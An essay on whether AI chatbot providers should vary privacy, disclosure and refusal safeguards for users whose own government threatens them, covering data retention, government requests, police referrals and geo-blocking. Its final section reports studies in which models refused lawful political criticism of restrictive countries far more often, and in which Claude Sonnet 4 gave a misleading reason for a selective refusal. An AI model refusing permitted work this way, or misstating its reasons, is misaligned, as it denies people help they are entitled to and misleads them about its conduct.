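# Should AI providers vary safeguards for users whose government is the adversary?

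## What a provider can vary, and what a hostile state can demand

An AI chatbot runs on the servers of a company, the provider, and a conversation with it usually leaves a record there. For some users, the adversary (the party they need protection from) is their own government, which may demand the record, restrict the answers they can get, or punish them for asking. Providers limit harm to users and by users through safeguards, which here means the rules and design choices that govern privacy, logging, disclosure and the requests a model declines. A uniform safeguard is the same for every user, while a country-specific safeguard is stronger, weaker or absent depending on the user's country. Whether people with a hostile government should get country-specific safeguards is partly an ethical question, but it also depends heavily on what a state can obtain and whether the provider can tell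 who needs protecting.

### The path of a conversation

A journalist in Egypt, where the government has jailed reporters and critics, might ask a chatbot what the police may lawfully do to her at an unauthorised demonstration.

She first needs an account. When a user creates one, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collects her name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also asked for a phone number from a country it serves, according to its help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Many countries make people register SIM cards in their own name, so a phone number can identify her.

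When her phone connects, the provider logs her Internet Protocol (IP) address, which identifies her connection, along with the time, the device and a rough location worked out from the address. Her telephone company also sees the connection. Encryption in transit hides her words from the company, but usually not the fact that her phone contacted ChatGPT at a quarter past nine. A state that controls the network can collect that record without asking anyone abroad, and can match it to the provider's log of addresses if it ever obtains that log. It can also block the service.

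Lawyers call the details of who wrote a prompt, when and from where "non-content data", and the prompt itself "content". American law generally protects content more closely, so police can often get non-content data with a subpoena but need a warrant for content. Because chatbots are new, people still argue over how these categories apply to them. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) notes that courts have already treated search queries and text entered into web forms as content, which makes it hard to see why a prompt would be anything else. The digital-rights group EFF argues that chat logs require a warrant, and gives "how to protect myself at a protest" as an example of what the logs can reveal.

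None of this binds an Egyptian court. Egypt can issue its own legal process (the general term for subpoenas, warrants, court orders and their foreign equivalents), but that process has less force against a company with no office, staff or servers in the country. This gives a state one reason to seek access by other means.

Automated checks may scan an exchange for signs of misuse before or after the model answers. A question about avoiding the police at a demonstration could plausibly trigger a flag. This matters for privacy because a flag can lead to an employee reading the conversation and the provider keeping it longer. The law professor Theodore Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that all five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that reviewed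 chats can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores possibly for seven.

A state can also put pressure on a provider's staff to get user data. If the provider employs anyone in Cairo, officials can summon that person and threaten them with prison without going to court. What the employee can hand over depends on what they can access. A company can block its local sales team from accessing user data, but officials can still threaten the employee, and head office may comply to protect them.

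Stored conversations are the most valuable records a hostile state can demand. Retention is how long a provider keeps a record, including after the user deletes it. OpenAI removes deleted conversations and Temporary Chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal, safety and security reasons. One legal exception is the preservation request, in which an investigator asks a company to keep data while a formal demand is processed. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that such requests quietly override the user's deletion. He also describes a newer kind of demand, the reverse-prompt warrant, which names no suspect and asks for everyone who typed a given prompt. Police who had not known of the journalist could identify them from the provider's answer.

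A provider also has to store its logs in some country. Data localization laws require companies to keep data about a country's residents within that country, where its police can physically reach it. An officer with a local order can then go to the data centre, and the provider's lawyers in California may not learn of it until afterwards.

The police may not need the provider. If they take her phone while the app is logged in, they can scroll through her history. In a similar American case, investigators searching the home of a defendant named Heppner took notes he had produced with Claude, according to the financial news outlet Blockworks. His lawyers later identified about 31 such documents, including reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) reports that the judge refused to treat them as privileged. No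 retention rule at Anthropic would have kept those documents from the prosecutors.

### Democracies, and good reasons to ask

Hostile states don't form a short, stable list, because even a country with independent courts can be the adversary of a particular user on a particular subject. American users ask chatbots about abortion pills as well as protests, and American prosecutors have begun to ask for chat logs. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, date the first government demands to the autumn of 2025. They add that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* weakens the government's main argument, that anyone who types into a company's system has given up their privacy in the text.

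States also ask for data for reasons that most people would endorse. Christakis discusses the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the shooting at Florida State University and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, which all raised the question of when a provider should pass an alarming conversation to the police. A rule that withheld all data from every government would protect people planning attacks as well as journalists. The provider can't easily sort requests by country either, because the same ministry may use the same form to request data about a kidnapping and about a blogger.

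### The four things a provider can vary

The provider can change what it stores. Under zero data retention, it keeps no prompts or answers once it has served the request. Storing less makes misuse harder to catch, since the provider also uses logs for that purpose. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic moved the other way and required 30 days' retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safety rules. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". Exempting dissidents from logging would leave a gap in that monitoring, and people pretending to be dissidents could request the same exemption.

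A provider can vary which orders for user data it accepts, whether it fights them, and whether it warns the user. OpenAI (2026) promises to hand over data only under valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. Disclosure rules only matter for data that exists and that the provider can read. Some companies, including Apple and Meta, have started to build systems in which they cannot read the conversation, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

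A provider can change what the model refuses. A model can refuse openly or by giving an evasive or partial answer. The journalist's interest here differs from her interest in privacy. If the model won't discuss Egyptian protest law with people in Egypt, her log stays harmless, but she goes to the demonstration uninformed. A provider might add that refusal because the government insisted or because the provider itself thought the answer would endanger her, and the refusal would look the same to her in both cases.

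Finally, a provider can decide whether to serve the country at all. If it leaves, it creates no new logs for the state to demand, but a journalist there can no longer get answers from it.

### Working out which country a user is in

Any country-specific safeguard needs a signal of the user's country, and providers use several that can conflict. The most formal is the company that the user contracts with. OpenAI serves residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company and most other people through an American one, and it tells governments to direct their requests accordingly. Its groupings are inconsistent for Britain, where users get the same privacy policy as people in the European Economic Area but are not served by the Irish company. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also has one version that is a contract with the American parent, Anthropic,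 PBC, and another that is a contract with Anthropic Ireland.

Providers largely rely on users to state where they live. Payment details are harder to fake, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that paying with a method from outside the supported countries will lead to a block. The IP address is the easiest signal to collect, since it arrives with every request.

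It is also the easiest to change. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server elsewhere, and the provider sees that server's address. If the journalist connects through Amsterdam, she appears to be in the Netherlands. If the provider had introduced shorter retention for Egyptian addresses, she would miss out on it because she used a VPN to hide from her government, while a colleague without one would get it.

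Travel causes smaller problems. OpenAI tells customers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, and that they should clear their browser's cookies if the error persists after they return home. Exile is more serious. If the journalist flees to Berlin, she soon has a German address, bank card and phone number, and every signal places her outside Egypt. Her sources and parents are still in Cairo, and so are the officials who want to read her conversations. None of these signals shows which government wants to harm her, which is what matters for her safety. An Egyptian policeman assigned to her case would also get any extra protection the provider gave to people in Egypt.

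The remaining option is to let users choose. Anthropic already lets business customers choose data residency (storage inside a chosen region) and inference residency (running the model on machines in that region), according to its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. Without such instructions, it may send commercial traffic to the United States, Australia, and selected countries in Europe and Asia, according to its *Where are your servers located?*. A privacy setting open to everyone would spare the provider from guessing who is in danger. However, it would help only those who found it, and if few people besides dissidents switched it on, a hostile state would have reason to demand a record of who had.

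### Withdrawing the service

Geo-blocking means withholding content or a feature in one country while leaving it available in others. Withholding the whole product is the crudest version, and both companies practise it. In June 2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* had no entry for China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela or North Korea. The April 2026 list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* had the same gaps and several more:

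| Country | ChatGPT (June 2026) | Claude (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran, Belarus | no | no |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | yes | no |
| Eritrea, Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Yemen | yes | no |
| Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | yes | yes |

Neither list can be read as a ranking of repression. Both companies serve Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan, but only one serves Afghanistan. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate list of the places it leaves out. A country can also be missing for mundane reasons. Anthropic left out Canada when it extended Claude to 95 countries in 2023, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reported.

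Anthropic has given reasons for part of its policy, a September 2025 rule barring companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) argues that authoritarian governments can compel such firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. The journalist also faces the danger that a state will coerce those within its reach, but the rule's stated aim is to keep Anthropic's technology from serving hostile militaries and intelligence services. A critic of the Chinese government who lives in China gains nothing from the rule and already has no lawful access to Claude.

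A democratic government can also cut off access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. It thought the finding too minor to justify a recall, but complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

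The order depended on nationality, but an IP address cannot distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from her American neighbour. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they now need internal controls to establish nationality. The obvious control is to ask for an identity document, which Anthropic had already begun to do in what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the user presents a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, a contractor, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to and will disclose them where valid legal process requires it.

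For someone in Belarus who reaches Claude through a VPN, such a check makes connecting riskier. A Belarusian passport doesn't prove that she is in Belarus, since an exile in Vilnius carries the same one and may use the service freely. But if she completes the check, she adds her legal name and face to an account that held a foreign network address and perhaps a borrowed phone number. If she declines, she may lose the feature that prompted the check. OpenAI also warns that it may block or suspend the accounts of people who connect from unsupported places. A ban doesn't necessarily erase the record, because OpenAI may keep data from accounts it has banned for breaking its usage policies.

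## What OpenAI keeps of ChatGPT conversations and gives to governments

An account ban is one of several ways a conversation can stay on file after the user wants it deleted. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis describes four ways a stored conversation can leave the user's control. The provider may report the user to the police, a state may compel the provider to hand over data, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain the records, or someone may steal them. He finds that the features people like, such as saved history, memory and links to email and files, also make the record more valuable to whoever gets it. If the chatbot has memory, one demand can produce a profile that took months to build.

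Disclosure rules don't stop a government with capable hackers from stealing conversations, so it matters a good deal how much OpenAI keeps. On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and normally for up to 30 days after that. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu accounts set their own retention periods. Some businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) have a zero data retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The Egyptian journalist has a personal account, so that agreement isn't open to her.

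### The same request from three police forces

OpenAI's current policy on government requests for user data took effect on January 1, 2026. Where the user lives determines whether OpenAI's Irish or American company handles a request. For example, police might want the name behind an account and a month of its conversations because the user asked about an unauthorised demonstration.

An Ohio detective investigating an Ohio resident can get the resident's name, email address and payment details from OpenAI with a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. To get the conversations, he needs a warrant or its equivalent. His request must identify the account unambiguously and specify the records and the period he wants, and OpenAI gives him only what he specified.

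An Irish officer investigating an Irish resident needs an order authorised by a judge to get either the resident's name or their conversations from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore gives an Irish user's name more formal protection than an American's.

An Egyptian officer investigating the journalist has to approach the American company. OpenAI may accept an Egyptian order directly if the order would bind a company in Egypt and disclosure is consistent with American law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. Otherwise it will tell him to go through the American government, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty. American officials can generally refuse treaty requests that target political speech, and an American judge must issue the warrant for any conversations. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days at an investigator's valid request and for another 90 if asked again,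 but a treaty request can take longer than that. A few American allies, including Britain, have agreements that let their police send orders directly to American companies.

The direct route is more worrying for the journalist. A state that writes its own surveillance laws can easily produce an order that would bind a local company, so requiring one filters out very few requests. American law is a firmer barrier, at least for content. The Stored Communications Act generally stops the providers it covers from giving content directly to foreign governments, but leaves them much freer to hand over non-content data. Whether the Act covers chatbots is still open to argument. Stanford CIS argues that it does, because American courts have for more than 20 years treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. If a court disagreed,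 the Act would not protect the content of the journalist's conversations.

The user's name and IP address already lack that protection, and they may be enough for a police force that wants to find her. Their main protection is OpenAI's promise to respect human rights norms, which also appeared in an earlier version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024). The promise applies to every government, including the American one, so it is formally a uniform safeguard, though it would probably block far more requests from Egypt than from Ireland.

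OpenAI hasn't explained how it applies this test. It could judge each request on its facts, but the officer making the request supplies most of them and can write "fraud" on a form when looking for a critic. Or it could refuse all direct requests from a list of countries. That would be harder to get around, but it would also delay a legitimate request about a kidnapping until it had gone through the treaty process. I think refusing is safer for non-content data, since the emergency exception would still be available for the kidnapping.

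To use that exception, an official has to describe the emergency and explain why there is no time for a court order and how the data would help. A hostile state can invent an emergency, so users' protection depends heavily on how sceptical OpenAI's staff are. OpenAI reported that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, which suggests that its staff don't just take an official's word for it.

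OpenAI also promises to tell users about a government demand before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as a danger to someone. If a gag order prevents notice, OpenAI tells the user when the order expires. An early warning could give the journalist time to alert her sources, find a lawyer or leave the country. But the policy doesn't specify which country's law can forbid the notice. If OpenAI treated an Egyptian secrecy order as binding, she wouldn't learn of the demand in time to take any of these steps.

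Exile improves her position somewhat. Once she lives in Berlin, the Irish company provides her service, and Egyptian officials have to go through diplomatic channels and Irish legal process, except that the company may accept some foreign orders directly if they comply with Irish and EU law and pass the human rights test.

The policy also covers demands to remove or restrict content. Officials must write from a government email address and explain their legal basis, and OpenAI weighs the effect on the human rights of the people concerned. OpenAI only reserves the right to notify users of these demands, which is weaker than its promise about requests for their data.

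### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish transparency reports, which count government demands and usually show how often the company handed over data. In this table, the figures in brackets are the number of requests that led to disclosure.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
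| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which gives only the number of requests received. Non-content and content requests were each about eleven times as numerous as in OpenAI's report for late 2024. Some of that increase must reflect ChatGPT's growth, but police have clearly learned that chatbot records exist and are worth asking for.

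The counts also show that OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024, before government demands are usually said to have begun. Suarez and Mieczkowski date the first American government demands to the autumn of 2025, which can only be true of demands that became public.

Anthropic reports far fewer requests, so its lower rate of disclosure for non-content data is weak evidence that it resists more than OpenAI does. A request can also fail for other reasons, such as the account not existing or the police withdrawing the request. Anthropic also reports seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. OpenAI leaves these requests out of its figures, although they can cause a conversation to be kept after the user tries to delete it.

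Neither company breaks its figures down by country, so outsiders can't tell how many requests Egypt, for example, sent OpenAI, or how many of those OpenAI rejected on human rights grounds. They therefore can't check the promise that matters most to users with a hostile government.

American national security demands are even harder to assess, because companies are allowed to report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. These demands can cover the content of conversations as well as users' names. The published figures are of almost no use to a foreigner whose adversary is the American government.

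### A court order that treated Europeans differently

The clearest example of a country-specific safeguard at OpenAI came out of a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organisations had sued the company for training its models on their articles. They suspected that some users deleted chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced those articles, and they wanted those chats as evidence.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, explains that the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws entitled them to have erased. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but she declined within days, saying it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI against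 the value of the evidence.

The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. At a hearing on May 27, the judge clarified that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI also listed ChatGPT Edu and customers with zero data retention as unaffected. It had nothing to preserve for the zero data retention customers because it had never stored their prompts or answers.

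OpenAI appealed to the district judge while it kept negotiating with the news organisations. On October 9 the court approved a deal under which OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended as of September 26. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts agreed on by the parties.

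For everyone else, OpenAI continued to store a limited set of data dating from April to September 2025. The April data presumably survived because chats deleted that month were still inside the 30-day window when the judge issued her order. If a user in Dublin and a user in Cairo had both deleted a conversation in July, by late October OpenAI was free to erase the Dublin user's but could still be storing the Cairo user's.

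OpenAI opposed the order on behalf of all its users, but it won a permanent exemption only where European privacy law strengthened its case. Maatman and colleagues describe the exemption as privacy compliance. It therefore followed the strength of data protection law, which is a poor guide to who is in danger. Most of the people it helped live under governments with independent courts, and it did not cover users in Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

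European law didn't prevent the retention either. OpenAI had to keep Europeans' deleted chats, along with everyone else's, for nearly five months. Maatman and colleagues conclude that American courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as sufficient reason to destroy evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A provider could also use such a system to delete some countries' data sooner, so the technical obstacles to country-specific retention look modest. Identifying which users belong in which group is still the harder problem. In its post, OpenAI refers to conversations "originating from" Europe but doesn't explain how it determined their origin. If it relied on IP addresses, connecting through a VPN server in Amsterdam might have accidentally released the journalist's chats from the hold.

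OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the archive, and only to meet legal obligations. A valid warrant is one such obligation, so a government that met OpenAI's conditions might obtain a conversation that the user believed she had deleted.

In December 2025 the court in the same lawsuit ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, nearly all from people with no connection to the case. Within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million, according to Christakis. The conversations in this larger demand were de-identified, meaning OpenAI had to remove details such as names. De-identification works less well for conversations than for most records because people describe their jobs, families and towns in the text itself.

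A lawsuit brought by her adversary is a more realistic threat to an Egyptian dissident than newspaper lawyers in New York. Ministers and their business allies sue critics for libel, and a litigant can try to obtain chat records that the police could not. OpenAI has a separate procedure for civil requests. It answers those that are validly served and notifies users first where it legally can (OpenAI, 2026).

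### When the provider calls the police

OpenAI also sends information to the police without waiting for a request. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms, scan conversations and behaviour for signs of a violation. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context and decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on. A smaller group of serious cases gets a deeper investigation. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies law enforcement.

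This process failed in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for activity related to gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned the user but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, that user killed eight people, including five students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Most of them were killed at the local secondary school.

CFJC Today's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) reported that Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and complained afterward that it offered no "substantial new safety measures". Two days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent them a list of changes. O'Leary (2026) wrote that when reviewers examined the killer's account in June 2025, they did not find the credible and imminent planning then required for a referral. OpenAI had since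 loosened its criteria, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and it would now report the same account. She also said that the killer had opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. OpenAI promised to get better at catching repeat offenders and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

The lawsuits add to the pressure on OpenAI to report users to the police. On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege that reviewers wanted to tell the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court and stresses that no judge has tested any of the claims. The central claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which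 the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have a duty to protect that person. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company.

Jeong Ho-seon (2026), in *AI & LAW*, a column for the Korean news outlet iNews24, points out that a provider that looks for dangerous conversations may have more legal responsibility than one that never looks. Under Korean law, Jeong adds, a company could face a negligence claim if it doesn't report such a conversation and a privacy claim if it does.

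Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other law enforcement agencies. Governments sent it 146 requests for content in the first half of the year. The periods differ, and a referral needn't include a full transcript, but OpenAI now seems to start at least as many of these cases as the police do. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't reveal which countries or agencies received the referrals.

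One case OpenAI cited shows how a referral can cross a border. A farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was detained for 54 days, then released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over what he typed without ChatGPT's replies.

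OpenAI's published rules would not prevent a similar referral to Egypt. No provider appears to have named countries whose police it will not contact. Anthropic's privacy policy has similarly let it share consumers' conversations with the police since July 2026 on a "good faith belief", without a court order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. If a provider sent all its referrals through the FBI, it would not have to deal with foreign police itself. But American officials would then decide whether to pass them to Egypt, and they may have their own reasons to please the Egyptian government.

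A question about protest law shouldn't meet OpenAI's threshold, which concerns violence and doesn't depend on what Egypt calls terrorism. But OpenAI could make mistakes, and some cases are borderline. Someone whose brother has died in custody, for example, might write in a rage about killing the officer responsible. A mistaken report about that message could lead to a frightening police visit in Vancouver and to torture in Cairo. Under the same threshold, the expected harm from a false alarm is therefore far greater in Cairo, which is a strong reason to vary this safeguard even if the others stay uniform.

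But a provider that never contacted the Egyptian police would sometimes leave someone at risk of murder without help. A higher threshold for contacting them would be a reasonable compromise, perhaps with a rule that staff send only what the police need to find the person at risk. OpenAI also has responses that don't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. So far, the only country-specific change OpenAI has announced to its referrals is the direct line to the Canadian police, which makes reporting easier.

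### EFF's three promises

In December 2025 EFF asked AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders for user data in court, warn users before complying with a demand for their data, and regularly publish the number of demands they receive, counting bulk orders separately. A bulk order seeks data on many people at once, as a reverse-prompt warrant does.

OpenAI's policy partly meets the first promise. It requires American police to identify an account, which a request for everyone who typed a certain phrase can't do. But a judge can still sign such an order, and OpenAI hasn't committed to fighting it. Its resistance to The New York Times is only somewhat encouraging, because the logs might also have helped prove copyright infringement, so OpenAI had its own reasons to keep them out of court. Anthropic says it challenges or rejects overly broad requests, which is closer to what EFF wants, but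 it doesn't promise to litigate either. EFF also points to Google, which complied with bulk demands for location data for years and then redesigned its storage so that it could hardly answer them.

OpenAI does most of what EFF asks on notifying users. Anthropic also promises to notify users, but its policy on government requests is less explicit that it will do so before disclosing their data. The larger gap is that OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users when it has reported them to the police. EFF wrote the promises it asks for with legal demands in mind, not these referrals. OpenAI has obvious reasons not to warn someone who may be about to kill, but they weaken once the danger has passed. It could notify the user then, as it does when a gag order expires.

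Both companies publish regular counts, but neither lists bulk orders separately. Starting in early 2027, OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report every six months. It hasn't said whether the report will show referrals by country.

EFF didn't ask for figures by country, probably because its argument rests on the American Constitution, which gives little protection to foreigners abroad. Those figures would be the most useful addition for the journalist in Egypt. Google and Meta have published country figures on government requests for years, so it can be done. If OpenAI reported how many requests each government made, how many it rejected on human rights grounds and how many users it reported to each country's police, she could judge the risk before typing anything.

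## Tests of whether models refuse more for some countries

Figures on government demands wouldn't show whether a chatbot will answer the journalist at all. A model might refuse more often when a request is about Egypt, when it comes from an Egyptian IP address, or when the user says she is Egyptian. These are easy to confuse, but they harm different people. If the subject matters, a Thai student in Brisbane may get no help mocking the king of Thailand. If the address matters, the journalist can get around the problem with a VPN. If her stated nationality matters, she can avoid the problem by not mentioning it, unless the chatbot has saved it from an earlier conversation.

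Researchers have tested each possibility, but on different models and with different questions. They mostly looked for variation that no company had announced, rather than the local versions that some providers build for governments.

### The country a request is about

The clearest evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board rules on disputes over what people post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 its researchers sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing a leader or institution. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. The other two asked the model to justify violence against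 the leader or institution and to write a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

The researchers repeated these requests for ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States either lack such laws or hardly enforce them. The requests for each place covered four targets (a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general), and the researchers sent each request five times. They collected 13,524 responses and lost another 476 to technical failures. Software sorted the responses into refusals and answers, and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal.

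The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive countries and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Calvert notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that they refused 45% of those about China. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive country as for a permissive one. Because the study covered only ten places, the plausible range was wide, from under 3 to 27.

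The averages hide very large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The table uses the Board's short names, and its "Claude Sonnet 4" is the model Anthropic sells as Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4, which isn't in the table, often refused requests for criticism, almost regardless of the target. It refused 47.5% of requests even for Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States.

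Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write one against President Erdogan of Turkey, it attributed the refusal to a rule covering any political figure "regardless of country". A user who saw only that reply would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

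Refusals don't follow the laws on criticism very closely. People in Taiwan can mock their president freely, but Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan, although Turks go to prison for insulting him. The models may be responding to how sensitive a subject sounds as much as to whether criticism is illegal.

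An earlier test found no such gap. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which covers mostly older models, a model that refused a lot of material from one country also refused a lot from the others. Both results could be right, since results depend heavily on which models are tested. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of either. According to the same paper, standard bias tests discard refusals before scoring the answers, which could lead companies to miss such gaps.

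The Oversight Board found no comparable gap for its other requests. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups of countries, and nearly all the requests involving violence (94% for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones). When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one.

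Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually because of human rights abuses, yet it advised against protesting in all five restrictive countries. Risk to the user seems to explain much of the advice against protesting. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive countries. The models conflated whether a protest is justified with whether it is safe to attend, and requiring a yes or no answer probably encouraged that. The two DeepSeek models differed in that they advised against protesting every time the target was Chinese.

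All the queries were in English and came from an Australian address, through programming interfaces rather than consumer apps. The study therefore doesn't show how these models treat people in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, but it does show that some models refuse to produce political speech for people who have a legal right to it. Egypt wasn't among the ten places tested, so the study has no results for the journalist's own president.

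### Where the user connects from

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the computer security conference NDSS in February 2026, tested whether a user's location affects models' replies. The researchers sent questions through VPN servers in 12 countries, including Egypt. They drew on 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. Only eight models' replies can be used to test the effect of location, because the researchers ran the other seven models on their own servers.

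The study measures "moderation", which is much broader than refusal. Hard moderation is an outright refusal. Soft moderation includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers, changes of subject and false information.

Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. The gap is small and may come from which models were available there. Only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 answered from Russia, because the other companies blocked the connection. That left in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate of any model in the study (38.4%), and left out GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6%). This could raise the Russian average even if each model treated users from every country alike. On political questions, the moderation rate from Russia was about 15% below average.

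The mix of models can't explain differences within a single model. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its replies to political statements about Germany more than 50% of the time when the connection came from India, about 35% of the time from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. Repression doesn't explain these differences very well either, because Freedom House, whose ratings the researchers used, classes both India and Brazil as partly free and Germany as free.

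I'm cautious even about the Gemini result. The researchers mostly sent each question once, and a model can answer the same question differently by chance. Each set combined ten fixed questions with up to ten drawn at random, so the questions may have differed somewhat between locations.

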